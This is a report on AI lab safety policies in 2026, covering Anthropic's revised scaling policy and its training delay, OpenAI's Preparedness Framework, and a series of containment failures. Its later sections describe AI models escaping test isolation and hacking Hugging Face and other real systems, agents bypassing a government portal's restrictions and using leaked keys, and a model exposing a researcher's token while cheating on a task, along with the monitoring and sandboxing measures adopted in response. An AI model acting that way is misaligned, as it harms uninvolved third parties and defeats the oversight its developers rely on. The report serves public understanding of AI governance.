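- On 26 October 2026, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration in its development "until after it has occurred".
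- On 2 November, it added that this had already happened to it in the past. This version also said that Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold for doubled progress.
- On 10 November, it said that it had determined that it met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". It removed a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

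In its 9 November system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The model did not seem close to replacing all the company's researchers.

The two statements are compatible because the system card assesses one model, while the second test in the policy concerns the pace at which a series of models improves. Anthropic can meet that test by expecting a doubling it has not yet observed. A company could reasonably believe that its current model falls short and that the models in training will raise the pace to the threshold.

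The determination is still hard to evaluate. Anthropic did not tell investors which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected from them or when. Its forecasts for future models are among the evidence that METR could not publish. Anthropic had said in the system card that it would soon publish more about acceleration, but Zinner, writing on 12 November, found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

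### Why the evidence arrives late

Anthropic acknowledged in the prospectus that much of its evidence "is derived from lagging indicators". Researchers use a model to make discoveries, apply those discoveries in training a new model, and only then test the result. One high score could reflect a one-time jump, so the company needs results from several models before it can tell that the pace has changed. By then it has already done the research that caused the acceleration, and it may be using the resulting models to do more.

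METR's study shows how long this takes. AECI scores began to rise faster in October 2025. A year later, METR's confidence interval still ran from 1.5 to 2.8, which includes paces well below the threshold and far above it.

Data on unreleased models can shorten the delay. METR dated each model from the day most Anthropic employees could use it, which may be long before its public release, if it is released at all. Mowshowitz argues that the public models alone could still be explained by a single jump around the release of Claude Mythos, with no lasting change of pace, but he thinks this explanation no longer works once the internal models are included. Outsiders who rely on public releases would therefore notice an acceleration later than the company does.

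Tests of individual models are becoming less useful as a substitute. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reported that the relevant abilities of public models were also getting harder to measure.

The words "observe or expect" in Anthropic's policy are meant for this situation. They let the company act in time by relying on a forecast, but they also make its decision harder to check. An outside evaluator can recalculate a trend from past scores, as METR did, but a forecast depends on the company's judgement about models that do not exist yet, and the best evidence for it is the kind Anthropic most wants to keep secret. In this case the incentives make the announcement more believable, because a company about to sell shares has little reason to exaggerate the risk of losing control over its own research. But a company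 that wanted to avoid crossing a threshold could use the same discretion to keep its forecasts just below a doubling.

### What the determination changes

Anthropic told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold. Its policy no longer requires it to pause at that point, although it did delay training in November 2026. Anthropic promises ambitious security research, systematic tests of its models' behaviour, and what it calls an "eyes on everything" state, in which it logs all critical AI development and uses AI to search the logs for threats from employees and models. The logs address a danger described in the prospectus: parts of Anthropic's research may become difficult for any group of people to understand and control. Some of this work was under way long before November, so reaching the threshold did not prompt it. Anthropic had launched the security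 projects by April, for example.

The clearest new duty is outside review. If a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out information that a safety researcher would need to judge the risk, Anthropic must give a nearly unredacted version to an outside reviewer, who publishes an assessment. A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the threshold for automated research. But the November 2026 determination was about the company's pace and its future models, and Anthropic had just judged that Mythos 5.2 did not cross the threshold. On a literal reading, Anthropic has met the threshold but has no model that triggers the review. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps oversee the company, can still request a review, and Anthropic can choose to arrange one.

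## Anthropic's promise to pause and its withdrawal

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy required it to stop work on a model that reached a threshold before the matching safeguards were ready. GovAI quotes the company's promise "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards "that will keep risks below acceptable levels". Anthropic dropped this promise in version 3.0, arguing that a developer should not bind itself to stop while its rivals carry on. Nine months later, it delayed training its next model, although no rule required it to.

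### What the promise required

The promise bound only Anthropic and covered training as well as release. It was based on the absolute level of danger from the company's models, so Anthropic could not normally justify going ahead by pointing to a more reckless competitor. Anthropic's own leaders judged whether the safeguards were good enough.

The promise had one exception, which GovAI traces through the policy's versions. In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if someone was scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent and AI could help prevent it. The second version, from October 2024, had a much broader exception that allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if any other developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then put significant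 effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

From then on, an ordinary competitor could release Anthropic from its promise. But the exception was in a footnote, and GovAI reports that many people took the promise as binding and that Anthropic did not correct them. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, calls the old commitments to pause "implied" and considers the move away from them the biggest change in the new version. Others argue that the promise was stronger than that, and the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) supports them. It describes the 2024 revision as "maintaining our commitment not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards, and does not mention that the revision broadened the exception.

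### How version 3.0 works

The new policy separates what Anthropic will do from what it thinks every developer should do, and lists both for each threshold. For automated AI research, it recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that their models would not significantly help anyone cause a catastrophe. The argument should cover a leading state that steals the weights and an employee with full access, even the chief executive. Anthropic thinks this would probably require security at about RAND's SL4. Its own plan for the same threshold includes security research, logging and testing, but it does not promise that level of protection. Anthropic expects to lead the industry, but does not guarantee that its models will be safe enough.

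The recommendations call for arguments because Anthropic found that lists of required controls, written years ahead, were too rigid. The company admits that one developer may accept an argument that another would reject, and would prefer third parties to decide which arguments are adequate.

Anthropic also began publishing a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals for security, safeguards, policy and alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend). One early goal was to propose a "regulatory ladder" of laws that become stricter as the risk rises. The goals are not hard commitments. Anthropic grades its own progress in public and can change a goal, though it says it will try not to weaken one just because it can't reach it. Anthropic says its teams built safeguards faster because the old policy required them for launching models, and it hopes the Roadmap will have a similar effect.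 The Roadmap probably puts less pressure on teams, since missing a goal is embarrassing but does not delay a launch.

Anthropic now uses Risk Reports to decide whether to proceed. It must estimate the absolute risk from its models, even if their marginal risk (what they add to the risk from rivals' models) looks small, and explain whether the benefits justify the absolute risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve the report. If marginal risk plays a "major role" in the decision to proceed, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve it too. If Anthropic considers the industry-wide risk high and relies partly on marginal risk, it must also use the report to compare its models and safeguards with competitors' and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

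This approval requirement is the closest the new policy comes to a means of stopping Anthropic, because the board or the Trust can refuse. But the policy sets no standard for when they should refuse, and it does not specify who decides whether marginal risk played a major role. Anthropic could conclude that the risk from AI is unacceptably high, publish that conclusion and continue with the board's consent.

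### When Anthropic would still have to delay

Appendix A of the policy contains three commitments that depend on competitors. In the table, "highly capable" means that a model crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research.

| Situation | Trigger | Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead | It has a highly capable model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay development and release as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
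| Competitors have strong safety measures | It has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or close to one, can make such an argument | Match or exceed their protection, and delay until it can |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | It has strong evidence that the safeguard is a significant improvement on its own, and could adopt it at a similar or lower cost than the competitor | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

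Anthropic therefore has to delay only if it is well ahead or if every serious rival is careful. It doesn't have to delay in a close race with at least one careless competitor, which is the situation it was most worried about when it rewrote the policy. A delay also shrinks the lead that made it obligatory, and if competitors caught up, Anthropic could resume without having shown that its model was safe.

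Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that it had met the threshold for automated AI research. That alone does not require a delay, because the commitments also call for evidence about competitors. Anthropic expects that it will often have too little information to tell whether the commitments apply. GovAI explains that under the old policy, Anthropic started with strict safeguards and could lower them if rivals were lax. Under the new one, it starts with weaker safeguards and strengthens them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. Uncertainty about rivals used to be a reason to keep the strict safeguards, but now it leaves the company free to continue.

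In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it might pause in other circumstances. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company promises that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even where Appendix A does not apply. This allows it to pause, but no outsider could show that it had failed to consider pausing.

### The collective-action argument

Anthropic's main reason for the change was a collective-action problem, in which parties who each act sensibly on their own produce a result that all of them would prefer to avoid. Its argument has roughly these premises:

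1. The risk of an AI catastrophe depends on what all the leading developers do.
2. If a careful developer pauses alone, others will continue with weaker safeguards.
3. The careful developer will then fall behind and lose its ability to do safety research and influence the industry, while the least careful developers set the pace.
4. This loss will add more risk than the pause removes.

The conclusion is that a careful developer should not promise to pause regardless of what others do. Anthropic does not state the fourth premise outright, but the argument fails without it. In February 2026, the company said the situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

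The table shows how the argument works for two developers, one more careful than the other. Each cell gives the chance of a catastrophe. The right-hand column is adapted from a comment by RogerDearnaley defending Anthropic's reasoning, posted under StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). The left-hand column is invented for illustration.

| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
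|---|---|---|
| Careful developer pauses | 5% | 40% |
| Careful developer continues | 10% | 20% |

The careful developer should do whatever its rival does. If the rival pauses, pausing lowers the risk from 10 to 5 percent. If the rival continues, pausing raises it from 20 to 40 percent. The careful developer should therefore promise to pause if the rival does, but not unconditionally. But the rival may consider itself the careful one and reason in the same way. Each then continues because it expects the other to, and the risk is 20 percent although both would prefer 5.

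The case against the old promise depends on the 40 percent figure. If a lone pause led to a risk of 15 percent instead, the careful developer should pause whatever its rival did.

### Whether a lone pause makes the world less safe

The best evidence for Anthropic's view is how close the race is. StanislavKrym quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as writing that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A company that stopped for a year would probably lose its place at the frontier.

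It is less clear that a company that paused would also lose its ability to do useful safety research. In the September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. The company could still study those models. It would miss problems that appear only in more capable models and might have less money for research, but this is a smaller loss than the argument suggests.

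Amodei wants Anthropic to lead a "race to the top", in which good safety practices help it win staff and customers, so that competitors copy them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) concedes that a leading company also accelerates the field, and that the strategy works to some extent for a company that is behind, though less powerfully.

Building on these concessions, Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's example encourages others to race toward superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) as well as toward better safety. He considers this a bad trade because he thinks even Anthropic's standard of safety is "woefully inadequate". Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that several prominent safety researchers have broken with the company in recent months, some of them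 arguing that it has pushed the industry closer to recursive self-improvement. If those critics are right, a pause by Anthropic would relieve some of the pressure on everyone else.

Amodei replies that Anthropic's record supports its strategy, and that the company has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that the company sometimes does the right thing at a cost, but says that at other times it does not.

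In the table, the rival's choice is also fixed, but a pause might change it. GovAI argues that a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic took the risks seriously, and could have prompted others to act. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, makes a similar argument about countries. He wants to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. If negotiations failed, he would resume research slowly. Nobody knows how rivals would respond to either signal.

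Anthropic's stated argument is strong against pausing indefinitely but much weaker against pausing for a month or two, since a leading company would rarely lose its place in that time. Anthropic could have kept a promise to pause for a limited time, and its argument does not explain why it kept no promise to pause at all.

### Whether developers can check on one another

A promise to pause if others do is useful only if each developer can tell what the others are doing. Company frameworks and reports are poor evidence of this because the companies write them themselves. In September, Amodei proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees, so that the evaluators could verify its safety practices and report incidents. He called this the key step for checking any commitment to slow down. Anthropic committed to giving this access without waiting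 for other companies and has since begun working with such evaluators.

Giving evaluators access does not automatically give rivals the evidence they need. Because of Anthropic's redactions, a competitor could read METR's conclusions about the company's pace of progress but not check them. Anthropic probably would not accept a similarly redacted report as "strong evidence" of a rival's safety, so it would have to disclose more itself or trust evaluators more.

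Amodei also acknowledges that some agreements between companies to slow down would be legally difficult without government support, presumably because of competition law. He says checking compliance in authoritarian countries would be even harder. So the assurance the argument requires is partly achievable among US companies but, for now, largely unachievable with Chinese ones.

### Anthropic's other reasons and GovAI's verdict

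Anthropic gave three reasons besides competition. It had found that models could approach a threshold without anyone being able to show they had crossed it, which made it hard to persuade others to act. The US government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. The safeguards for later thresholds might also be impossible for one company to build alone. Anthropic cited RAND's judgement that SL5, the highest security level, is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. If the old policy had come to require SL5, a pause could have lasted indefinitely. Anthropic could have defined the later safeguards loosely enough to meet them, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

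Another reason, GovAI reports, is that the old rule gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that it had reached a threshold, because admitting it could mean very costly safeguards or a pause. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold for automated research. This fits GovAI's explanation, because by then the admission no longer obliged Anthropic to stop.

GovAI at first reacted rather negatively to version 3.0 but became more positive on closer study. In its view, Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, kept it and used the exception, or dropped it openly and offered something else. GovAI prefers the last option to a promise that the company would not follow. It also values the Risk Reports, particularly because they cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally.

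This verdict depends on GovAI's belief that Anthropic was unlikely to pause anyway. The promise still had some value, because breaking it would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators. GovAI expects a Risk Report disclosing unacceptable risk to attract much less attention. It also notes that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

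Anthropic could have avoided some of the loss. GovAI suggests that it could have promised a minimum level of staff or spending for its safety goals, or required the board to approve the release of any model above a certain capability. A company can keep such promises whatever its rivals do, so the collective-action argument doesn't justify leaving them out.

GovAI also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without adding anything in return. The Future of Life Institute's panel found similar retreats at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, though this does not show that they were following Anthropic.

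### The delay announced in November 2026

On 30 November 2026, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced a delay to the company's next model. Press reports differed on what Anthropic had delayed. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported a pause in the general release of new advanced models, and Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, also described a delayed release. Nolan's headline referred to the release, but her article also described a delay in training. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, described a training delay too.

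In the passage of his essay quoted by StanislavKrym, Amodei writes that Anthropic "delayed the pretraining of our next model" by at least six weeks, moving the start from November to January. Pretraining, in which a model learns from a very large amount of data, is the first and usually most expensive stage of training. The later start will probably delay the release too, but the six weeks refer to pretraining. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, separately lists pausing model launches among the voluntary measures Amodei described, which may explain some of the confusion about what was delayed.

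Anthropic had decided it needed better alignment and better security for the model's weights before training the next generation. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. Nolan reports rumours from the preceding weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption, but the company had not confirmed them and some experts thought them overblown.

Besides the delay, Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work indefinitely, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. It also promised to try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research to make later models more capable.

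The announcement followed a difficult month for the company's reputation. Shortly before Anthropic's stock market debut on 19 November, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, declared in a statement that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. On the day of the debut, more than 100 protesters outside the company's San Francisco headquarters called for a ban on recursive self-improvement. One of the speakers was Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic over safety concerns.

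A commenter under StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay was "safety-washing", since Anthropic might just have finished pretraining some models and be ready to use its computing power for later stages of training. Another replied that someone inside the company would probably expose such a deception. Outsiders cannot tell from the essay what Anthropic would otherwise have done in November, though evaluators with access to its training plans might be able to.

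Lifland, who works on AI forecasts at the AI Futures Project, welcomed the essay but thought the delay would achieve little. In his group's model, it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which he considers a slight underestimate. The figure is probably so small partly because research continues during the delay, so the postponed model can be trained with better methods. He expects more from the 14-day waiting period, which would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of rapid AI-driven progress. These figures come from an uncertain model, but they suggest that delaying one stage of training does little to slow progress. Such a delay could still be worthwhile if Anthropic uses the time to protect the weights.

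### A delay that nobody could demand

The delay is evidence against the strongest version of the argument for withdrawing the promise. Anthropic delayed a major training run without first getting its competitors to promise the same, and Amodei evidently did not think this made the world less safe. The delay was not commercially disastrous either. Nolan reports that the shares rose by roughly 7 percent when the market opened, though a single day's price is a poor measure of a delay's cost. OpenAI had also paused some of its work that autumn, which may have made it easier for Anthropic to wait.

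The delay is much weaker evidence that discretion can replace an obligation. Under the old promise, Anthropic had to wait until its safeguards kept the risk acceptable, and people could have accused it of breaking its word if it resumed too early. Now, according to Johnson, it will extend the delay if it is "not satisfied" with its progress by January. Without a published standard, outsiders cannot tell whether a January start would be justified.

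A promise to pause matters most when pausing is expensive and a company's leaders would rather not do it. The November delay was short, Anthropic's leaders wanted it, and no competitor had obviously pulled ahead. It is therefore weak evidence of what Anthropic would do if a rival were about to release a better model and its own safeguards needed another year. Amodei says the company would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely, but that also depends entirely on the company's own judgement.

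### The case for legal limits

Amodei wants to solve the collective-action problem with a law that binds every frontier developer at once. He proposes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators embedded in companies, and limits on the pace of development. In passages Lifland quotes, he says the government should be able to block the public release, internal training, or internal use of models that pose an unacceptable risk, under a defined process that prevents arbitrary decisions. Ortutay reports that he also wants to block models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. This is close to the promise Anthropic withdrew in February, but it would also apply to Anthropic's competitors, and Anthropic would no longer be the final judge.

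He also proposes a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. The aim is to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human intervention or understanding. Lifland estimates the waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, assuming the requirement began in January 2027 and applied to every small improvement. Lifland supports the idea but wants a longer wait.

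Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. He would also keep companies liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz strongly agrees with both points. The proposals also partly address GovAI's complaint from earlier in the year that Anthropic should push harder for regulation if it really believed no company could solve the problem alone.

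Anthropic withdrew its promise partly because it could not always tell whether its models had crossed the thresholds, and a regulator enforcing a law would face the same uncertainty. Lifland thinks disputed judgements are unavoidable at present, but he would rather the government made them than the companies. To slow progress, he prefers a cap on the computing power companies use for AI research, which would not require judging whether a particular model is safe.

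US law would also leave Chinese developers free to continue. Amodei believes the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions, and wants it to seek cooperation with China while restricting exports of AI technology. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead, and so would probably require an international agreement.

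## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and the containment failures of 2026

OpenAI twice stopped training some of its most capable models in the months before Anthropic delayed its training run. Both pauses followed incidents in which models that OpenAI was testing or training had reached computers outside the company. OpenAI had designed its Preparedness Framework mainly to decide when a model was safe to release, but it had not released the models mainly responsible for these incidents.

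### The versions of 2023 and 2025

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) came out three months after the first version of Anthropic's RSP. In April 2025 OpenAI replaced it with version 2.

| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Tracked risks | Cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; model autonomy | Biological and chemical weapons; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |
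| Risk levels | Low, medium, high, critical | High, Critical |
| Condition for release | Safeguards bring the risk down to medium or lower | At High, safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
| Condition for further development | Safeguards bring the risk down to high or lower | At High, security controls; at Critical, a halt until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Timing of tests | Before, during and after training, including whenever effective compute more than doubles | Before each covered release, and during development if forecasts justify it |
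| Outside checks | Independent audits of test results | Outside tests if OpenAI thinks them warranted and they are feasible |
| Careless rivals | No provision | OpenAI may adjust its safeguards, under conditions |

Under both versions, OpenAI's leaders can go ahead without the agreement of the company's internal Safety Advisory Group, though the board can overrule them.

The 2023 version required OpenAI to score each model twice in every category, with and without safeguards. OpenAI could still release a model that scored high without safeguards if the safeguards lowered its score to medium. OpenAI later called this method flawed, and now assesses each safeguard separately. The old method probably gave too much credit for trained refusals, which a jailbreak can defeat. But it did specify how low the remaining risk had to be, while the current standard, "sufficiently minimize", leaves that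 to the people making the decision.

Some thresholds became easier to reach. In 2023 a model was Critical for cybersecurity if it could, without human help, find and exploit zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's makers) "across all software projects". In 2025 it only had to do so in "many hardened real-world critical systems". This made the rule stricter, and OpenAI used the new wording when it judged a model to be Critical in 2026. Under the old wording, OpenAI could have argued that exploiting many systems didn't meet the threshold, although that wording also covered models that could plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target.

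The biology thresholds became harder to reach. In 2023, a model counted as High if it helped an expert create a new kind of threat, and as Critical if it would let anyone make a known weapon. In 2025, OpenAI removed the known-weapon condition from Critical and moved the expert condition there from High, limiting it to new threats that are highly dangerous.

For AI self-improvement, a model reaches Critical if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets OpenAI make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keep up that pace for several months. OpenAI calls the second test a lagging indicator. A model would meet it much later than Anthropic's threshold, which is set at a doubling of progress and allows for forecasts. At the High level, where a model helps as much as giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, OpenAI promises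 only stronger security.

### The categories OpenAI dropped

The 2023 version treated persuasion as a possible source of catastrophe. A model was rated critical if it could convince almost anyone to act against their own interest. In one of the two worked examples, OpenAI would hold back a model with high persuasion risk until safeguards had reduced the risk to medium.

Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm, which is death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It also thought that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. In its announcement, OpenAI said it would address persuasion through its Model Spec (its public description of how models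 should behave), restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. These measures limit what models and customers may do, but no level of persuasive ability now requires OpenAI to withhold a model.

OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a new list of "research categories", which it studies without setting thresholds. It said that people without access to classified work cannot fully study nuclear weapons development. It also moved most of the old autonomy category to this list, because it did not think it understood the threats well enough to track them. Under the 2023 framework, a model was critical if it could escape with its own weights under OpenAI's existing security, and OpenAI would have had to add safeguards before developing it further. Under the 2025 framework, if a model could survive, copy itself and resist shutdown, OpenAI planned to make these abilities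 a tracked category.

### If a rival has weaker safeguards

In 2025, OpenAI also added a clause that lets it adjust its requirements in a capability area if another developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities in that area and no comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must rigorously confirm the facts, judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to support that claim.

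The public acknowledgement is the most useful of these conditions, because outsiders would know that OpenAI had used the clause. Keeping stronger safeguards than the rival may require very little. If a competitor published the weights of a High model, anyone could remove its safeguards, so almost any protection at OpenAI would be stronger. The condition about overall risk is more demanding, but OpenAI judges its own compliance.

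Competitors can also affect OpenAI's decisions without the clause. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient for a release, it considers, among other things, the baseline risk from other companies' models. The capability threshold for biology is fixed relative to the tools of 2021, but the safeguards it triggers depend partly on what competitors have released. A rival's release could therefore lower those safeguards through an ordinary decision, with no public acknowledgement.

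### The promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. It promised the team 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. That promise should have been relatively easy to check. The 2023 framework names Superalignment among the teams that would help recommend safeguards.

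The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike said publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune that month, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that it had never received the promised share and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests.

The promise specified an amount of computing power but didn't say when within the four years OpenAI had to provide it. OpenAI could have spread the computing power evenly or left most of it to the fourth year, so nobody could have shown after ten months that it had broken the promise. The words "to date" also tied the amount to what OpenAI had in July 2023, so even full delivery would have been a shrinking share of its total as it bought more hardware.

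### The first High models

In July 2025 ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and run programs, became the first model OpenAI treated as High for biology. OpenAI had no definite evidence that the model could help a novice make a weapon and called the step a precaution, much as Anthropic had two months earlier with Claude Opus 4. OpenAI recalls in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that in June 2025 it set out plans for stronger safeguards, more testing, work with outside experts and tighter security because its models were approaching that threshold.

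In December 2025, OpenAI was already planning as though its new models could reach the High level in cybersecurity, Coulton (2025) reported in *OpenAI*. It first treated a model as High in that category in February 2026, when it released the programming model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI says it has strengthened its safeguards against misuse with each launch since then. They now combine trained refusals, classifiers and efforts to find attackers after an attack.

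Under the framework, OpenAI was also supposed to have safeguards against misalignment before "large-scale internal deployment" of a model with High cyber ability. This requirement was hard to interpret even when it was new. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, by ailabwatch, said only that such safeguards were "probably" required, and the question later led to a complaint under California law.

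### Tests that reached real systems

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, with safeguards reduced so that it could measure their full ability. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models got around the controls meant to isolate them, then compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reported that they had also hacked four other services.

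The model mainly responsible was an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, about the size of its commercial model GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). OpenAI began its security response on 5 July, a day after an internal service that the models had been misusing became unstable and stopped. The AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research published their own investigations. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world.

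Other developers had similar incidents. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described a simulation, but a set-up error had given the models internet access. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment but still judged the behaviour misaligned, because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. Meta and Google confirmed further cases, which CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) and The Indian Express reported in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (September 2026).

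Outside evaluators can also fail to contain a model. OpenAI disclosed that Irregular, a security company, had invented a target for a hacking exercise and given it a name that happened to match a real website's. The test environment was accidentally connected to the internet, and an OpenAI model attacked the real site, apparently taking it for part of the exercise.

Developers can prevent accidents like those at Anthropic and Irregular by checking network connections before each test. OpenAI's July incident is more worrying, because the barriers were in place and the models got past them.

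Agents also overstepped their instructions outside cybersecurity tests. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* lists several cases. In June an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian government portal for health statistics, and the authorities heard about it only in September. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records. Agents also used access keys they found online to get data from the US Census Bureau, and an internal model published a researcher's access token while trying to cheat on a theorem-proving task.

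### What the frameworks had foreseen

Thorough elicitation of the model's capabilities made the July incident more likely. Under OpenAI's framework, testers should use a version of the model that almost never refuses, with the best supporting software available. In cybersecurity tests, they therefore run the model in its most dangerous form, often before anyone has decided which safeguards it needs.

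OpenAI had foreseen part of the danger. It warned in its 2025 framework that a model able to bypass sandboxes (isolated computing environments) or monitoring could undermine its efforts to track and reduce every other risk. It listed restricted internet access as a possible safeguard against a misaligned model and required isolated workloads as part of its security for models rated High.

The gap was in what these promises covered. The safeguards against misalignment applied to large-scale internal deployment, and a test may not count as deployment. The framework also covers agents used solely within OpenAI, but only if they substantially advance the frontier of capability. A research model comparable in size to an existing product may not have met that condition. However, OpenAI did have isolation controls, so the incident was also partly a failure of a safeguard it had promised.

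The other frameworks of the time gave even less protection. According to METR's December 2025 summary, their security commitments mostly aimed to prevent theft of model weights, and their halting rules covered release and further development. Neither would have stopped a model from accessing other people's computers during testing. Anthropic's sabotage reports were more relevant, but they dealt mainly with harm a model might do to the company's own research and safety work.

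### Astra and the Critical threshold

On 7 August 2026, a month after the July incident, OpenAI had to apply the top level of its framework for the first time. It announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, a forthcoming model that was not involved in the attack on Hugging Face. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required.

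OpenAI's Preparedness Framework says that at the Critical level, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. The 2025 version did not define this standard, and OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. ailabwatch pointed out the gap at the time. In August 2026, OpenAI was still quoting the 2025 threshold and had apparently not defined the standard.

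OpenAI could reply that it had not yet determined that Astra was Critical. Anthropic's 2024 policy treated a model as having crossed a threshold if the company could not rule that out. OpenAI's framework calls for extra controls on a model that OpenAI forecasts will become Critical, but the halt applies only once the model reaches the threshold. The company could also argue that the controls it announced on 7 August were the missing specification. The list was plausible, covering isolated test environments, restricted network access, encryption of weights and monitoring, but OpenAI was still writing the standard when it had to meet it.

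OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, described a wider slowdown. The company had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI also disclosed that its monitoring had not covered all training and other use of models with tools. It estimated that the new monitoring would need about 20 percent as much computing power as running the monitored models. If a monitor flagged a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff were expected to pause the work unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

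Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) also describes changes to OpenAI's research network. The company removed potentially vulnerable shared services and separated riskier work from the internet, so that one compromised program would not automatically give access to everything else.

OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August. On 1 September, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was Critical. The model had scored 100 percent on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because it might have seen the test material in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. While taking it, Astra found and used two more flaws that nobody had known about.

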